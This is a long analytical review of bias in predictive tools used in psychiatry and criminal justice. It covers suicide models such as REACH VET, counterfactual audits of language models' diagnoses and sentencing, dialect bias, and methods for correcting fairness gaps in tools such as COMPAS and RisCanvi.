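There is little evidence that machine-learning models for predicting violence are used in routine care. Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues (2022) reviewed 20 studies in *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* and considered the models too preliminary for clinical use. Waypoint has yet to add the model to routine work, but two acute clinics in the Netherlands have piloted an algorithm that predicts violence. *Doubt or punish*, by Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, examines how it was used there.

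Some US health systems already use suicide prediction models in ordinary care. Kent names HealthPartners and the Veterans Health Administration, and says Kaiser Permanente's clinics use models that predict self-harm or suicide attempts. Coley's team tested models that predict suicide deaths, so their results do not directly measure bias in Kaiser's models.

The veterans' model, REACH VET, is the best publicly documented. Every month since 2017, it has flagged the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted suicide risk. Coordinators then ask clinicians to review these patients' care and contact them. The model had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

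REACH VET, the Veterans Health Administration's suicide prediction model, misses nearly all suicides. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recalculated its scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, it flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients. Of the 179 patients who died by suicide within 30 days, it had flagged only 3 or 4, a false negative rate of 98.1%. Flagged patients were still 19 times as likely as the rest to die by suicide. Counting suicide attempts as well as deaths raised the share of correct warnings to 5.2%.

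Successful outreach cannot explain such a high false negative rate. Even if outreach had prevented half of the suicides in the flagged group, the model would still have missed about 96%. Most of the misses occur because the model flags so few people, while suicides are rare and spread across a population of millions.

The programme seems to do some good, but it does not seem to reduce deaths. An earlier evaluation found about 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) compared flagged veterans with those just below the cut-off, before and after the programme began. It found no link between the programme and suicide deaths over periods of up to two years. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, since detecting a 10% change would have required about 1.4 million patients.

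Critics also complained about how the original model treated women. It gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women, and it left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. About one in three women veterans tell their VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men. Leaving it out is the same kind of mistake as leaving psychosis out of OxRec, because people with the missing risk factor score too low. The programme flags only the top 0.1% of patients, so each man whom the extra weight moves into that group displaces someone else.

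The VA launched a new version in 2025 that includes both risk factors and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 inputs, built on data from more than 7 million veterans, that identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. A model can perform equitably and still miss nearly everyone in every group, so the VA will also need to show that the new version leads to fewer deaths.

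## Language models asked to diagnose or to judge

Developers chose the inputs to the suicide and violence models, which they trained on hospital records. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from general text and has no fixed list of inputs. OxRec's formula uses only 13 answers, but a language model's answer can depend on any word in a case file, including the patient's name, the grammar of his statement and a police officer's description of him.

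### How bias gets into a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The model picks up the associations in that text, including stereotypes about who is dangerous, and learns less about people whose writing is rare in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. The share is low partly because the filters developers use to clean the text remove a disproportionate amount of writing in the dialect.

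Developers then ask human raters to compare the model's answers, and train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Much of this training uses a reward model, a second program that imitates the raters. Reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English, which pushes the language model towards the English of white Americans. Human feedback can also reduce bias, but mainly where raters notice it. They will reject an openly racist answer, but may not notice that a model gives worse answers about people whose race the text only implies.

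In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama a case of obsessive-compulsive disorder and asked them to rate possible diagnoses on a scale up to 7. When the case didn't mention trauma, the models rated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at about 1. When it mentioned sexual trauma, their average ratings rose to between 5.1 and 6.0. Some increase is reasonable, because PTSD requires a traumatic event. But a group that suffers more violence could receive more PTSD diagnoses this way even when its members have the same symptoms as everyone else.

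The instructions given with a case, called the prompt, can also change the model's answer. An institution can rewrite its prompt in a minute, and a model that passed a test with the old wording may fail with the new one.

### How a counterfactual audit works

Anyone can look up OxRec's weight for migration background, but a language model has no single weight for ethnicity. Auditors instead change the person's group and check whether the answer changes. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested diagnoses of anorexia in this way:

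1. They wrote clear cases, which met all the criteria for anorexia, and ambiguous ones, which had milder signs and could also fit other diagnoses.
2. At the top of each case they put a short description of the patient, covering gender, ethnicity, age, income, command of English and whether the patient lived in a city. Within each matched pair, everything below the description was identical to the letter.
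3. They sent all 1,152 versions to ten models, a basic and an advanced one from each of five families, and got 11,520 answers.
4. They sorted the answers into diagnoses.
5. They compared versions that differed only in the description, and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

The last step is necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Some auditors reduce this variation by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choice of words. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares the model's answer for each patient with its answer for a white man, using the same case and seed.

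In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases they did so about 24% of the time, and one word in the patient's description made a large difference. The odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latino patients. An odds ratio of 6.1 would raise a 20% chance of diagnosis to about 60%, which makes the diagnosis three times as likely, not six.

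Human clinicians tend to overlook anorexia in men and in ethnic minorities. The models only partly showed this pattern. They diagnosed anorexia more often in Asian patients than in white patients, and in men than in women. A hospital therefore cannot predict the direction of a model's bias from the biases of its own staff.

### What an audit can miss

A counterfactual audit tests for bias in the causal sense and does not show which answer is right, so a model that gave every patient the same wrong diagnosis would pass. The ambiguous anorexia cases had no correct diagnosis, so we cannot tell from the results whether the models missed anorexia in Black patients or diagnosed it too readily in Asian ones.

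A difference in diagnosis between men and women is not always a mistake. If an illness is more common in one sex, a clinician with two ambiguous cases that differ only in the patient's sex has some reason to suspect it more in the patient of that sex. The same argument supports using sex in a risk formula.

Auditors will also miss bias that is already in the patient's file. If nurses have been too quick to call a Black patient "threatening", that word stays in both versions of the file, so the model may give the same answer for both and appear fair.

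In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to recent versions of five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Some requests asked for a ranking of four profiles that were identical except for names suggesting different ethnicities. The models always declared a tie. When later shown the request and asked its purpose, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of answers. They may have declared ties because they recognised the test, but they also did so when the profiles differed only in a hobby, so they may have been responding to the otherwise identical content. Whichever explanation is right, the ties don't show how the models would rank people whose files differ.

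The researchers therefore hid the comparison among profiles of varying quality, and only 2% of answers then described it as a bias test. They also asked for individual ratings and yes-or-no decisions. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any difference between groups.

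This is good evidence that names have little effect in hiring, where the researchers collected the most data. The evidence is weaker for emergency patients, because the test could have missed a larger effect there. The audit did not cover courts or psychiatric wards, so it provides little evidence about them.

### Two psychiatric audits

For *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), a team led by researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a US medical centre, gave three versions of each of ten cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3. According to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*, one version did not mention race, one used a name common among Black Americans, and one used that name and stated that the patient was Black.

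Lutton (2025) reports in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* that two psychologists compared language models' answers and scored them for bias from 0 to 3. Most scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or lower. Scores for treatment were worse, and most models got 2.0 or more in the schizophrenia and anxiety cases. NewMes-15 had the most bias overall and Gemini the least.

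Some of the differences could matter greatly to a patient. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 recommended medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) except when the case stated that the patient was Black. In depression cases, Claude suggested guardianship, in which somebody else makes legal decisions for the patient, only when the patient was described as Black. In anxiety cases, Gemini put more emphasis on cutting down alcohol when the patient was described as Black.

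The study is too small to show how often this happens. Each model answered each version of each case only once, for 120 answers in total, so some differences may be random variation in the models' answers. The study also had no white patients, and comparing Black patients with patients of unstated race cannot rule out that a model changes its advice whenever a case mentions race. The psychologists scored the answers by comparing the three conditions, so their own expectations may have influenced the scores.

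Pendse and colleagues ran a much larger audit, with six models, 97 psychiatric training cases and 39 demographic groups. They analysed GPT-4o most closely because it was the most accurate, giving at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by ethnicity, but it was higher for women and lower for non-binary patients.

In 70.3% of cases, GPT-4o added diagnoses that were not in the answer key, and the bias appeared in what it added. It diagnosed antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement (grief at the loss of one's culture) only in patients of colour, and it used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men. The difference in diagnoses may be partly chance if these diagnoses were rare, but a false suggestion of antisocial behaviour in a court file could do real damage.

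The two audits disagree less than they seem to, since both found that a patient's race had little effect on the main diagnosis. The Cedars-Sinai team found larger differences in treatment, which Pendse and colleagues did not assess. An earlier review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, describes a similar split in general medicine. One study found no significant ethnic difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy, while another found that GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from under-represented groups.

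The anorexia audit did find large differences in diagnosis, but only in ambiguous cases. Training cases usually have an agreed answer, so a patient's ethnicity is less likely to affect the diagnosis. Real patients are often harder to diagnose than textbook cases, so audits based on training cases probably understate the bias that would occur in a clinic.

Nobody appears to have repeated either psychiatric audit on newer models. The closest thing to a retest comes from emergency medicine. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which nine models sometimes changed their recommendations, including whether a patient needed a mental health assessment, based only on the patient's background. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, then tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 demographic labels. GPT-5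 was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. Fong (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, tested the later GPT-5.1 on 46 psychiatric cases, but measured accuracy rather than bias.

### Dialect and the death penalty

The best-known legal experiment concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They showed each model short texts in either African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. Many of the African American English texts were paired with a standard American English text that had the same meaning, with differences such as "they be feelin" for "they feel".

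GPT-2 and two other early models linked African American English most strongly to adjectives such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These associations most closely matched white Americans' stereotypes from the 1930s. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Human feedback had improved what these models said about Black people but had not removed the prejudice against African American English.

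The researchers then asked the models to judge imaginary defendants. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. When told that a defendant had committed first-degree murder, they also chose the death penalty significantly more often if his statement was in that dialect. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern of stereotypes, so a general bias against non-standard English did not explain it.

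Those models are now obsolete, so the death-penalty result is mainly of historical interest, but the dialect effect persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 35 pairs of short texts with the same content. All 19 were more likely to call the writer angry when the text was in African American English, by 15 percentage points on average, although the difference was statistically significant in only nine. All 19 were also less likely to call the text professional. The anger result is more troubling because calling a writer angry is a claim about their state of mind, whereas many people would call any informal text unprofessional.

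On average, the models were 3 points more likely to call someone hireable if the person had a Black name rather than a white one, but 31 points less likely if the person wrote in African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that auditors most often look for. If so, an auditor who changes only the name on a defendant's statement could clear a model that is biased against the defendant's dialect.

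The format of the question may also affect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares two texts than when it rates them one at a time. The texts were tweets, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about asking a model which of two witnesses is more credible.

### Models as judges and jurors

The largest audit of sentencing uses Chinese cases. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth or the judge's age, to produce 177,100 versions. They left out cases in which the fact could legitimately affect the sentence, as a defendant's occupation may when the charge is taking bribes. They compared the prison terms that 16 models proposed.

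With 96 comparisons for each model and a 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about five apparent biases per model. The researchers therefore tested whether each model had more than chance could explain, and in the main test 14 of 15 did. When these traits made a difference, the models were generally more lenient to women and harsher to defendants officially registered as rural residents. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges in real cases. A statistically significant difference can still be small, so the count of biased models does not show how many months bias would add to a defendant's sentence.

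The models were also bad at sentencing. Their prison terms differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Models that came closer to the real sentences tended to have more biases, as one would expect if real sentences are biased too. Newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones. Most of the sample were small or medium-sized models that do not reason step by step, though a reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better.

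Models can also simulate jurors, and some lawyers use them to rehearse trials. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, gave 500 invented US cases to 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model simulated 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views. Conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones, and jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics. Adding a statement from the defendant made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models, though never by more than 0.6 points on a 15-point scale.

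Wu's results show how easily a prompt can change a verdict. They are not evidence that the models themselves lean left or right, because the prompt assigned their views. A lawyer who describes the imaginary jurors carelessly may get verdicts that depend more on the description than on the case.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that a person's prestige influenced language models less than it influences people. But the models tended more strongly than people to regard victims as morally good because they were victims. That could work against a defendant when the verdict depends on whether to believe the victim.

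No comparable audit of recent models seems to exist for bail decisions or for sentencing in US courts. The finding that names make little difference in hiring does not show that the same is true in these decisions, since developers have had much more reason to correct bias in hiring than in bail.

### Language models in forensic psychiatric reports

Forensic psychiatrists write reports for courts on questions such as whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. They could ask a language model to organise the records, draft the report or suggest a conclusion. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, supports using a model to organise the records, with safeguards, but opposes letting it shape the analysis or the opinion.

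The main argument for using a model is that it saves time. Forensic files can be very long, and a model can quickly produce a chronology for the psychiatrist to check against the records. In a study across six health systems, clinicians reported less burnout and did less paperwork after hours once they had AI note-taking software. Roof (2025), in *AI-Assisted Deception and the Emerging Challenge of LLMs in Forensic Psychiatry*, mentions that experts could also ask a model to criticize their own opinion or find weaknesses in an opposing expert's. Since human experts are biased too, Hudon argues that the fair comparison is between two imperfect ways of reasoning.

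The main argument against is that an expert must be able to explain an opinion under cross-examination. A language model can produce a fluent justification, but nobody can check whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Models also make factual errors. Hudon cites these figures for summaries of medical records:

| Model | Summaries with an invented statement | Summaries missing a relevant fact |
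|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 25% |

The Gemini figures come from a different study, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks. Hudon's view that omissions are the greater danger is convincing. A psychiatrist who checks every sentence of a summary against the file will catch an invented statement but will not notice that the summary leaves out a witness who contradicts the defendant.

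Roof adds that psychiatrists who rely on language models to think for them may lose the skills they need, and that trainees may never develop them. Defendants can use the same models to learn how to fake symptoms. Psychiatrists would then depend even more on noticing when a person's behaviour does not match their story, which a model working only from written records cannot do.

Courts and professional bodies have started to limit how experts use AI. Canada's Federal Court says that experts should disclose any use of AI when they describe their methods in a report. The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, treats AI-generated opinion as an extreme risk and regards a report written entirely by AI as a breach of the expert's duty. Putting a defendant's records into a public chatbot can also breach confidentiality.

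Hudon's distinction between clerical work and reasoning is sensible but hard to maintain. A summary affects the opinion because it determines what the expert notices. If a model calls Black men "disruptive" more often, as GPT-4o did in the audit by Pendse and colleagues, a psychiatrist who writes the whole conclusion may still start from a biased account. Summaries therefore need auditing for bias as well as accuracy.

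The case against AI-written opinions also rests more on a lack of evidence than on proven failures. Most of the studies Hudon cites concern ordinary clinical notes, and none compares a model with experienced forensic psychiatrists on the questions courts ask. In *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis*, Abreu Filho (2026) proposes conditions under which a model could support such assessments. The model's help must do more good than harm, given the local base rate and the seriousness of each kind of error, and an auditor must be able to trace its claims to evidence. The paper's demonstrations are only illustrative, so the proposal still needs to be tested on real cases.

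Hudon also recommends that experts who use a model record its version, the type of prompt and the source documents. If they also recorded the exact prompt, the opposing side could rerun the same file with only the defendant's ethnicity changed, as long as that version was still available.

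## Whether the bias can be corrected, and at what cost in accuracy

Developers can correct a biased tool when they choose the outcome label, prepare the training data, fit the model or set the cut-off. No correction can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ between groups, but some narrow the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy.

### Four corrections in one invented town

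Suppose a town has 1,000 defendants from group C and 1,000 from group D. In group C, 800 live in the north and 200 in the south. In group D, those numbers are reversed. Half the members of each group in each area have a recent conviction. Police rearrest 65% of group C members with a recent conviction and 55% of those without one. In group D, the rates are 45% and 35%. The tool labels anyone who scores 50% or more as high risk.

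If developers use the group as an input, the scores match these four rates, so the tool labels everyone in group C high risk and nobody in group D. If they remove the group, neighbourhood acts as a proxy for it. People in the north then score 61% with a recent conviction and 51% without one, while people in the south score 49% and 39%. The tool therefore labels everyone in the north high risk and nobody in the south.

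| Version of the tool | False positive rate, C | False positive rate, D | False negative rate, C | False negative rate, D | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group used as an input | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Group deleted | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 56% |
| Group deleted, data reweighted | 44% | 46% | 46% | 44% | 55% |
| Group deleted, separate cut-offs | 35% | 20% | 57% | 80% | 54% |

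Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others. A case's weight is the share of all defendants with that outcome, divided by the share of the defendant's own group with it. Half of all defendants were rearrested, but 60% of group C were, so each rearrest in group C counts as 50/60, or 0.83 of a case. Each person in group C who was not rearrested counts as 50/40, or 1.25 cases. In group D the two weights swap. Both groups now have a weighted rearrest rate of 50%, so living in the north no longer predicts rearrest. People score about 55% if they have a recent conviction and 45% if they don't, wherever they live.

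Developers can constrain the model without changing the data. They set the fitting program to find the most accurate rule that keeps the groups' false positive rates within, say, 5 percentage points of each other. In this town, both this method and reweighting would produce a rule that flags everyone with a recent conviction. In a larger model the two methods can give different results, because a constraint limits the errors directly, while reweighting changes only the base rates.

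Separate cut-offs can be applied without changing the data or the model. In the last row, people in group C need a score of 55% to count as high risk, while those in group D still need 50%. The method is crude here because the tool gives only four different scores.

A new outcome label changes what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose members of group D really reoffend as often as members of group C, but police fail to catch some of those who do. In a complete record, the reoffending rates would be 65% and 55% in both groups. A model trained on that record would give no weight to the neighbourhood. However, every score would be above 50%, so the court would need a new cut-off.

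Complete records of offending don't exist, but some labels are better than rearrest. RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, predicts whether a released prisoner will commit an offence within five years and return to prison to serve a sentence for it. Labelling this outcome takes work because some people return for crimes they committed before their first term. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) turned the legal rules into a program and checked it against existing labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. They then used it to label 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi had been trained on. Their label excludes arrests that don't lead to a prison sentence, but it still depends on whom the police catch.

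### Why deleting race often fails

In the invented town, deleting the group still left false positive rates of 80% and 20%. Deleting the neighbourhood as well would have solved the problem, but only because the neighbourhood contained no other useful information. In a real tool, dozens of inputs are partly proxies for race and partly signs of risk, so developers who removed them all would have little left with which to make predictions.

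Removing information such as sex or migration background can also make predictions worse, because the same fact may indicate different levels of risk in different groups. A tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk, and dropping migration background from OxRec raised migrants' risk scores.

The more effective corrections are legally difficult because they use race openly. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others. Separate cut-offs for each race look most like disparate treatment, since two defendants with the same score can get different labels because of their race. Reweighting and constraints require people's race only during training, and the finished tool does not use it as an input.

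The law professor Deborah Hellman argues that using race to decide which other facts a tool should consider is not necessarily disparate treatment. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* relies on this argument and adds that a correction is not affirmative action if it only undoes a distortion the tool introduced. These are scholars' arguments, and a court might not accept them. Disparate impact law applies to employment, housing and lending, but a defendant may not be able to use it to challenge a bail score.

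### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If risk scores are accurate, a court that can detain 100 people prevents the most crime by detaining the 100 with the highest scores. To equalise error rates between groups, it would have to release some of them and detain people with lower scores instead. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that a court that adopts the usual fairness rules has to accept, at least in theory, a little more crime.

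This is mathematically correct, because a program that searches for the most accurate rule cannot find a better one on the same data when it has fewer rules to choose from. In the town, accuracy fell from 60% to 56% when developers deleted the group and to 55% when they reweighted the data.

The loss in accuracy can be tiny, however, because many models are often about equally accurate, and some treat groups more equally than others. Singh and Castillo searched among models whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best they had found. On new cases, the largest gap in error rates between any two groups was about 5 points, compared with 15 for RisCanvi. The models they fitted without a fairness constraint already had a gap of only about 6 points, so most of the improvement did not come from the constraint.

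Accuracy in this argument also means accuracy at predicting the recorded label. Suppose again that group D reoffends as often as group C but police miss some of its offences. Measured against actual reoffending, the tool that only leaves out group membership is correct for 50% of people, and the reweighted tool is correct for 55%. Reweighting therefore raises accuracy on actual reoffending by five points, although it lowers accuracy on the recorded label by one.

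### Cofone and Khern-am-nuai on COMPAS

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, and Warut Khern-am-nuai, who studies information systems, make this argument about COMPAS in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They used 60,789 COMPAS scores from the Broward County data that ProPublica published, and estimated the effect of race on the score in three ways:

- Weighting gives more weight to people who are rare in their group, until Black people and everyone else have a similar mix of ages and other characteristics.
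- Matching pairs each Black person with a similar person who is not Black and drops people without a match.
- A causal forest uses many decision trees to sort people into small groups of similar people, and compares scores by race within each group.

With everything else equal, being Black reportedly raises a person's score by 12% to 19%, depending on which of three methods is used. All three methods assume that the data include every important difference between the people compared. If something is missing, all three will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is only limited support for the estimate.

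The article says that it controlled for criminal history, socio-economic status and location, but the first two seem to be missing. Its listed variables include age, sex, marital status, language and legal status, among others, but not criminal history or any measure of income, education or work. If Black defendants in Broward had longer records, part of the 12% to 19% reflects those records. With the same methods, being married also appears to lower a score by about 31%. Marriage itself is unlikely to have that large an effect, and a more likely explanation is that married defendants had shorter records.

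The estimate could also be too low. The list includes a recommended level of supervision, which presumably depends on the COMPAS score, so adjusting for it would hide part of any racial gap.

It is also unclear what it means for race to cause a score. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so changing only the race in someone's file would not change the score. Race can still affect the score through other facts, such as where a person grew up and how often police stopped them. The estimated effect of race therefore depends on which of these facts a researcher holds fixed, from the whole gap between the groups if none are fixed to zero if all are. The 12% to 19% falls between these extremes and is best read as the gap that remains after adjusting for the facts that happened to be in the data.

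### Did the model amplify the bias?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next fitted a logistic regression to the same data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that common models make bias worse and that COMPAS probably worsens it at least as much.

Models can amplify a gap between groups. In the invented town, police rearrest members of group C 1.5 times as often as members of group D, but the tool with the group deleted flags members of group C four times as often. This happens because the cut-off falls between the two neighbourhoods' scores. The average scores, 54% in group C and 46% in group D, are closer together than the rearrest rates, so a judge who saw percentages instead of labels would see a much smaller difference. The same amplification would happen if the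 arrest records were fair, so it doesn't prove that the data are biased.

The conclusion about COMPAS does not follow. COMPAS's developer keeps the original training data secret. The article's "training dataset" consists of scores that COMPAS had already given to people in Broward, so the regression learned to imitate COMPAS. The result shows that the imitation was more unequal than COMPAS, but it does not show whether COMPAS was more unequal than its own training data.

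### What happened when they imposed fairness

The article then applies two constraints, equalized odds and demographic parity, the second of which requires the tool to label the same share of each group high risk. Both reduced the models' accuracy for Black people, and demographic parity reduced it most, from 76% to 53%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this loss does not harm society, because rearrest is a biased measure of crime. They argue that a constraint makes no one less safe if it corrects the scores by no more than the bias in the arrest data.

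They also checked the models against records of who reoffended within two years. The table gives the results from their published counts. Each constraint has its own starting model.

| | Wrongly flagged, Black | Missed, Black | Wrongly flagged, others | Missed, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | 18% | 41% | 6% | 69% |
| After demographic parity | 1% | 95% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Before equalized odds | 27% | 24% | 10% | 50% |
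| After equalized odds | 8% | 51% | 3% | 72% |

The model with demographic parity achieved equality by labelling almost nobody high risk (14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others). A county could get nearly the same result without using a tool. This is easy to overlook because the article first uses "false positive" to mean a person wrongly labelled high risk, but in these results uses it to mean a reoffender wrongly labelled low risk.

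The equalized-odds model is better evidence for their view. Its predictions were correct for 74% of Black people and 78% of others, within about a point of the accuracy of the model without the constraint. It wrongly flagged far fewer people than that model did but missed many more reoffenders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two mistakes. Despite the constraint, error rates still differed between the groups.

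Their main argument is sound but incomplete. Accuracy against a biased label is the wrong measure, as the invented town shows. But nobody can tell whether a constraint corrects the scores by the right amount without estimating how biased the arrest records are, and the article admits that a constraint could correct too much. Whether scores should be raised or lowered may also depend on the offence. If the records overstate drug offending by Black people but understate their violent offending, lowering Black defendants' scores for violence would add to the error.

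### Corrections tested on psychiatric data

Trials on psychiatric data suggest that bias can be corrected with less loss of accuracy. *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues, 2022) used data from 3,192 admissions to a psychiatric department in Utrecht. Its models used data from each patient's first 14 days to predict whether staff would give the patient benzodiazepines, which are addictive sedatives, during the rest of the stay. Such a model could identify patients at risk of taking the drugs for too long. The patient's sex influenced the predictions, although clinically it should not affect the prescription.

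The researchers treated one prediction as favourable and measured the gap by dividing how often women got it by how often men did. A ratio of 1 means no gap. They measured performance with balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right.

| Model | Ratio of women to men | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 83.4% |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.87 | 83.0% |
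| Logistic regression, fairness penalty in training | 0.89 | 79.3% |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 84.3% |
| Random forest, reweighted | 0.83 | 84.7% |

Reweighting narrowed the gap between men and women with almost no loss of accuracy, while the penalty lowered accuracy by about four points and narrowed the gap only slightly more. The labels were what staff had prescribed, so if staff gave sedatives to the wrong patients, an accurate model would repeat the mistake whether or not it treated men and women alike.

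*Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods of correcting bias in four populations: 911 young Americans, many of whom had been at risk of maltreatment, 4,184 French students, 36,259 Americans from a national survey and 461,033 people in a British health study. Before correction, the models usually detected a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men. The gap was 11 percentage points in the British data and 41 among the young Americans.

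Besides deletion and reweighting, the researchers tried adjusting the other inputs until they had the same distribution in every group, adjusting the predicted probabilities, and setting a separate cut-off for each group. They made 32 comparisons across different models, populations and traits such as sex, ethnicity and income. In each one, they scored the corrections on accuracy and fairness together. Separate cut-offs scored best in 18 comparisons, reweighting in 12, and each of the two adjustments in one. Deletion never scored best, removed only part of the gap and usually reduced accuracy.

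Dang and colleagues devised the cut-off method that scored best, so an independent test would be useful. Their scoring also favours the method, because they count unequal rates of missed depression as unfair but not unequal rates of false alarms. Leaving out false alarms is reasonable for a screening test but not for a score that can lead to seclusion.

Correcting the gap for one trait often widened it for another, so a hospital that corrects for sex should then recheck for ethnic bias. Among the young Americans, every method of closing the gap between the sexes noticeably reduced accuracy, probably because there were too few cases.

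### When equally accurate models disagree

Having many equally accurate models to choose from helps developers who want a fairer one, but it is awkward for the person being scored, whose label can depend on which model the developers happen to choose. In the invented town, one rule could flag only people who live in the north and have a recent conviction, while another could flag everyone who meets either condition. Each rule is correct for 55.5% of defendants, yet the two rules label half of all defendants differently.

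Singh and Castillo measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same Catalan prisoner. They built 78 simple points-based models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. They also derived a formula for the worst case, which shows that if 78 models were each wrong about 30% of people, two picked at random might agree on only 57% of people. Pairs of the real models agreed on 91% of prisoners, even though the models gave the same facts very different weights. All 78 gave the same answer for roughly 70% of prisoners, and most of the others were close to the cut-off.

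The two researchers propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of these models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. idw's press release *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (10 November 2026) quotes Singh as saying that a higher score would be hard to justify if it resulted from a chance choice among equally good models. The table shows how the proposal performed on 1,881 people released in 2019.

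| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5% | 84% | 55% |
| One new model, without a fairness constraint | 43% | 17% | 70% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 28% | 31% | 71% |

The proposal would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people than a single new model would, but it would miss about 77 more reoffenders. It is therefore worthwhile unless missing a reoffender is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Prisoners who will not reoffend would be worse off than under RisCanvi, because RisCanvi labels so few people high risk.

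Part of the proposal's success may come from the training data. Nobody could yet know which people released between 2015 and 2018 would go five years without reoffending, so Singh and Castillo included only the known reoffenders from those years. About 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. The models therefore tended to overstate risk, and taking the lowest score offset some of that. A single model with a higher cut-off might have done as well, and would be easier to explain to a prisoner.

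The rule's results also depend on how many models developers build. Adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so a prison service with 1,000 models would label fewer people high risk than one with 78. The service would have to fix the number in advance, or the choice of number would make the labels arbitrary again.

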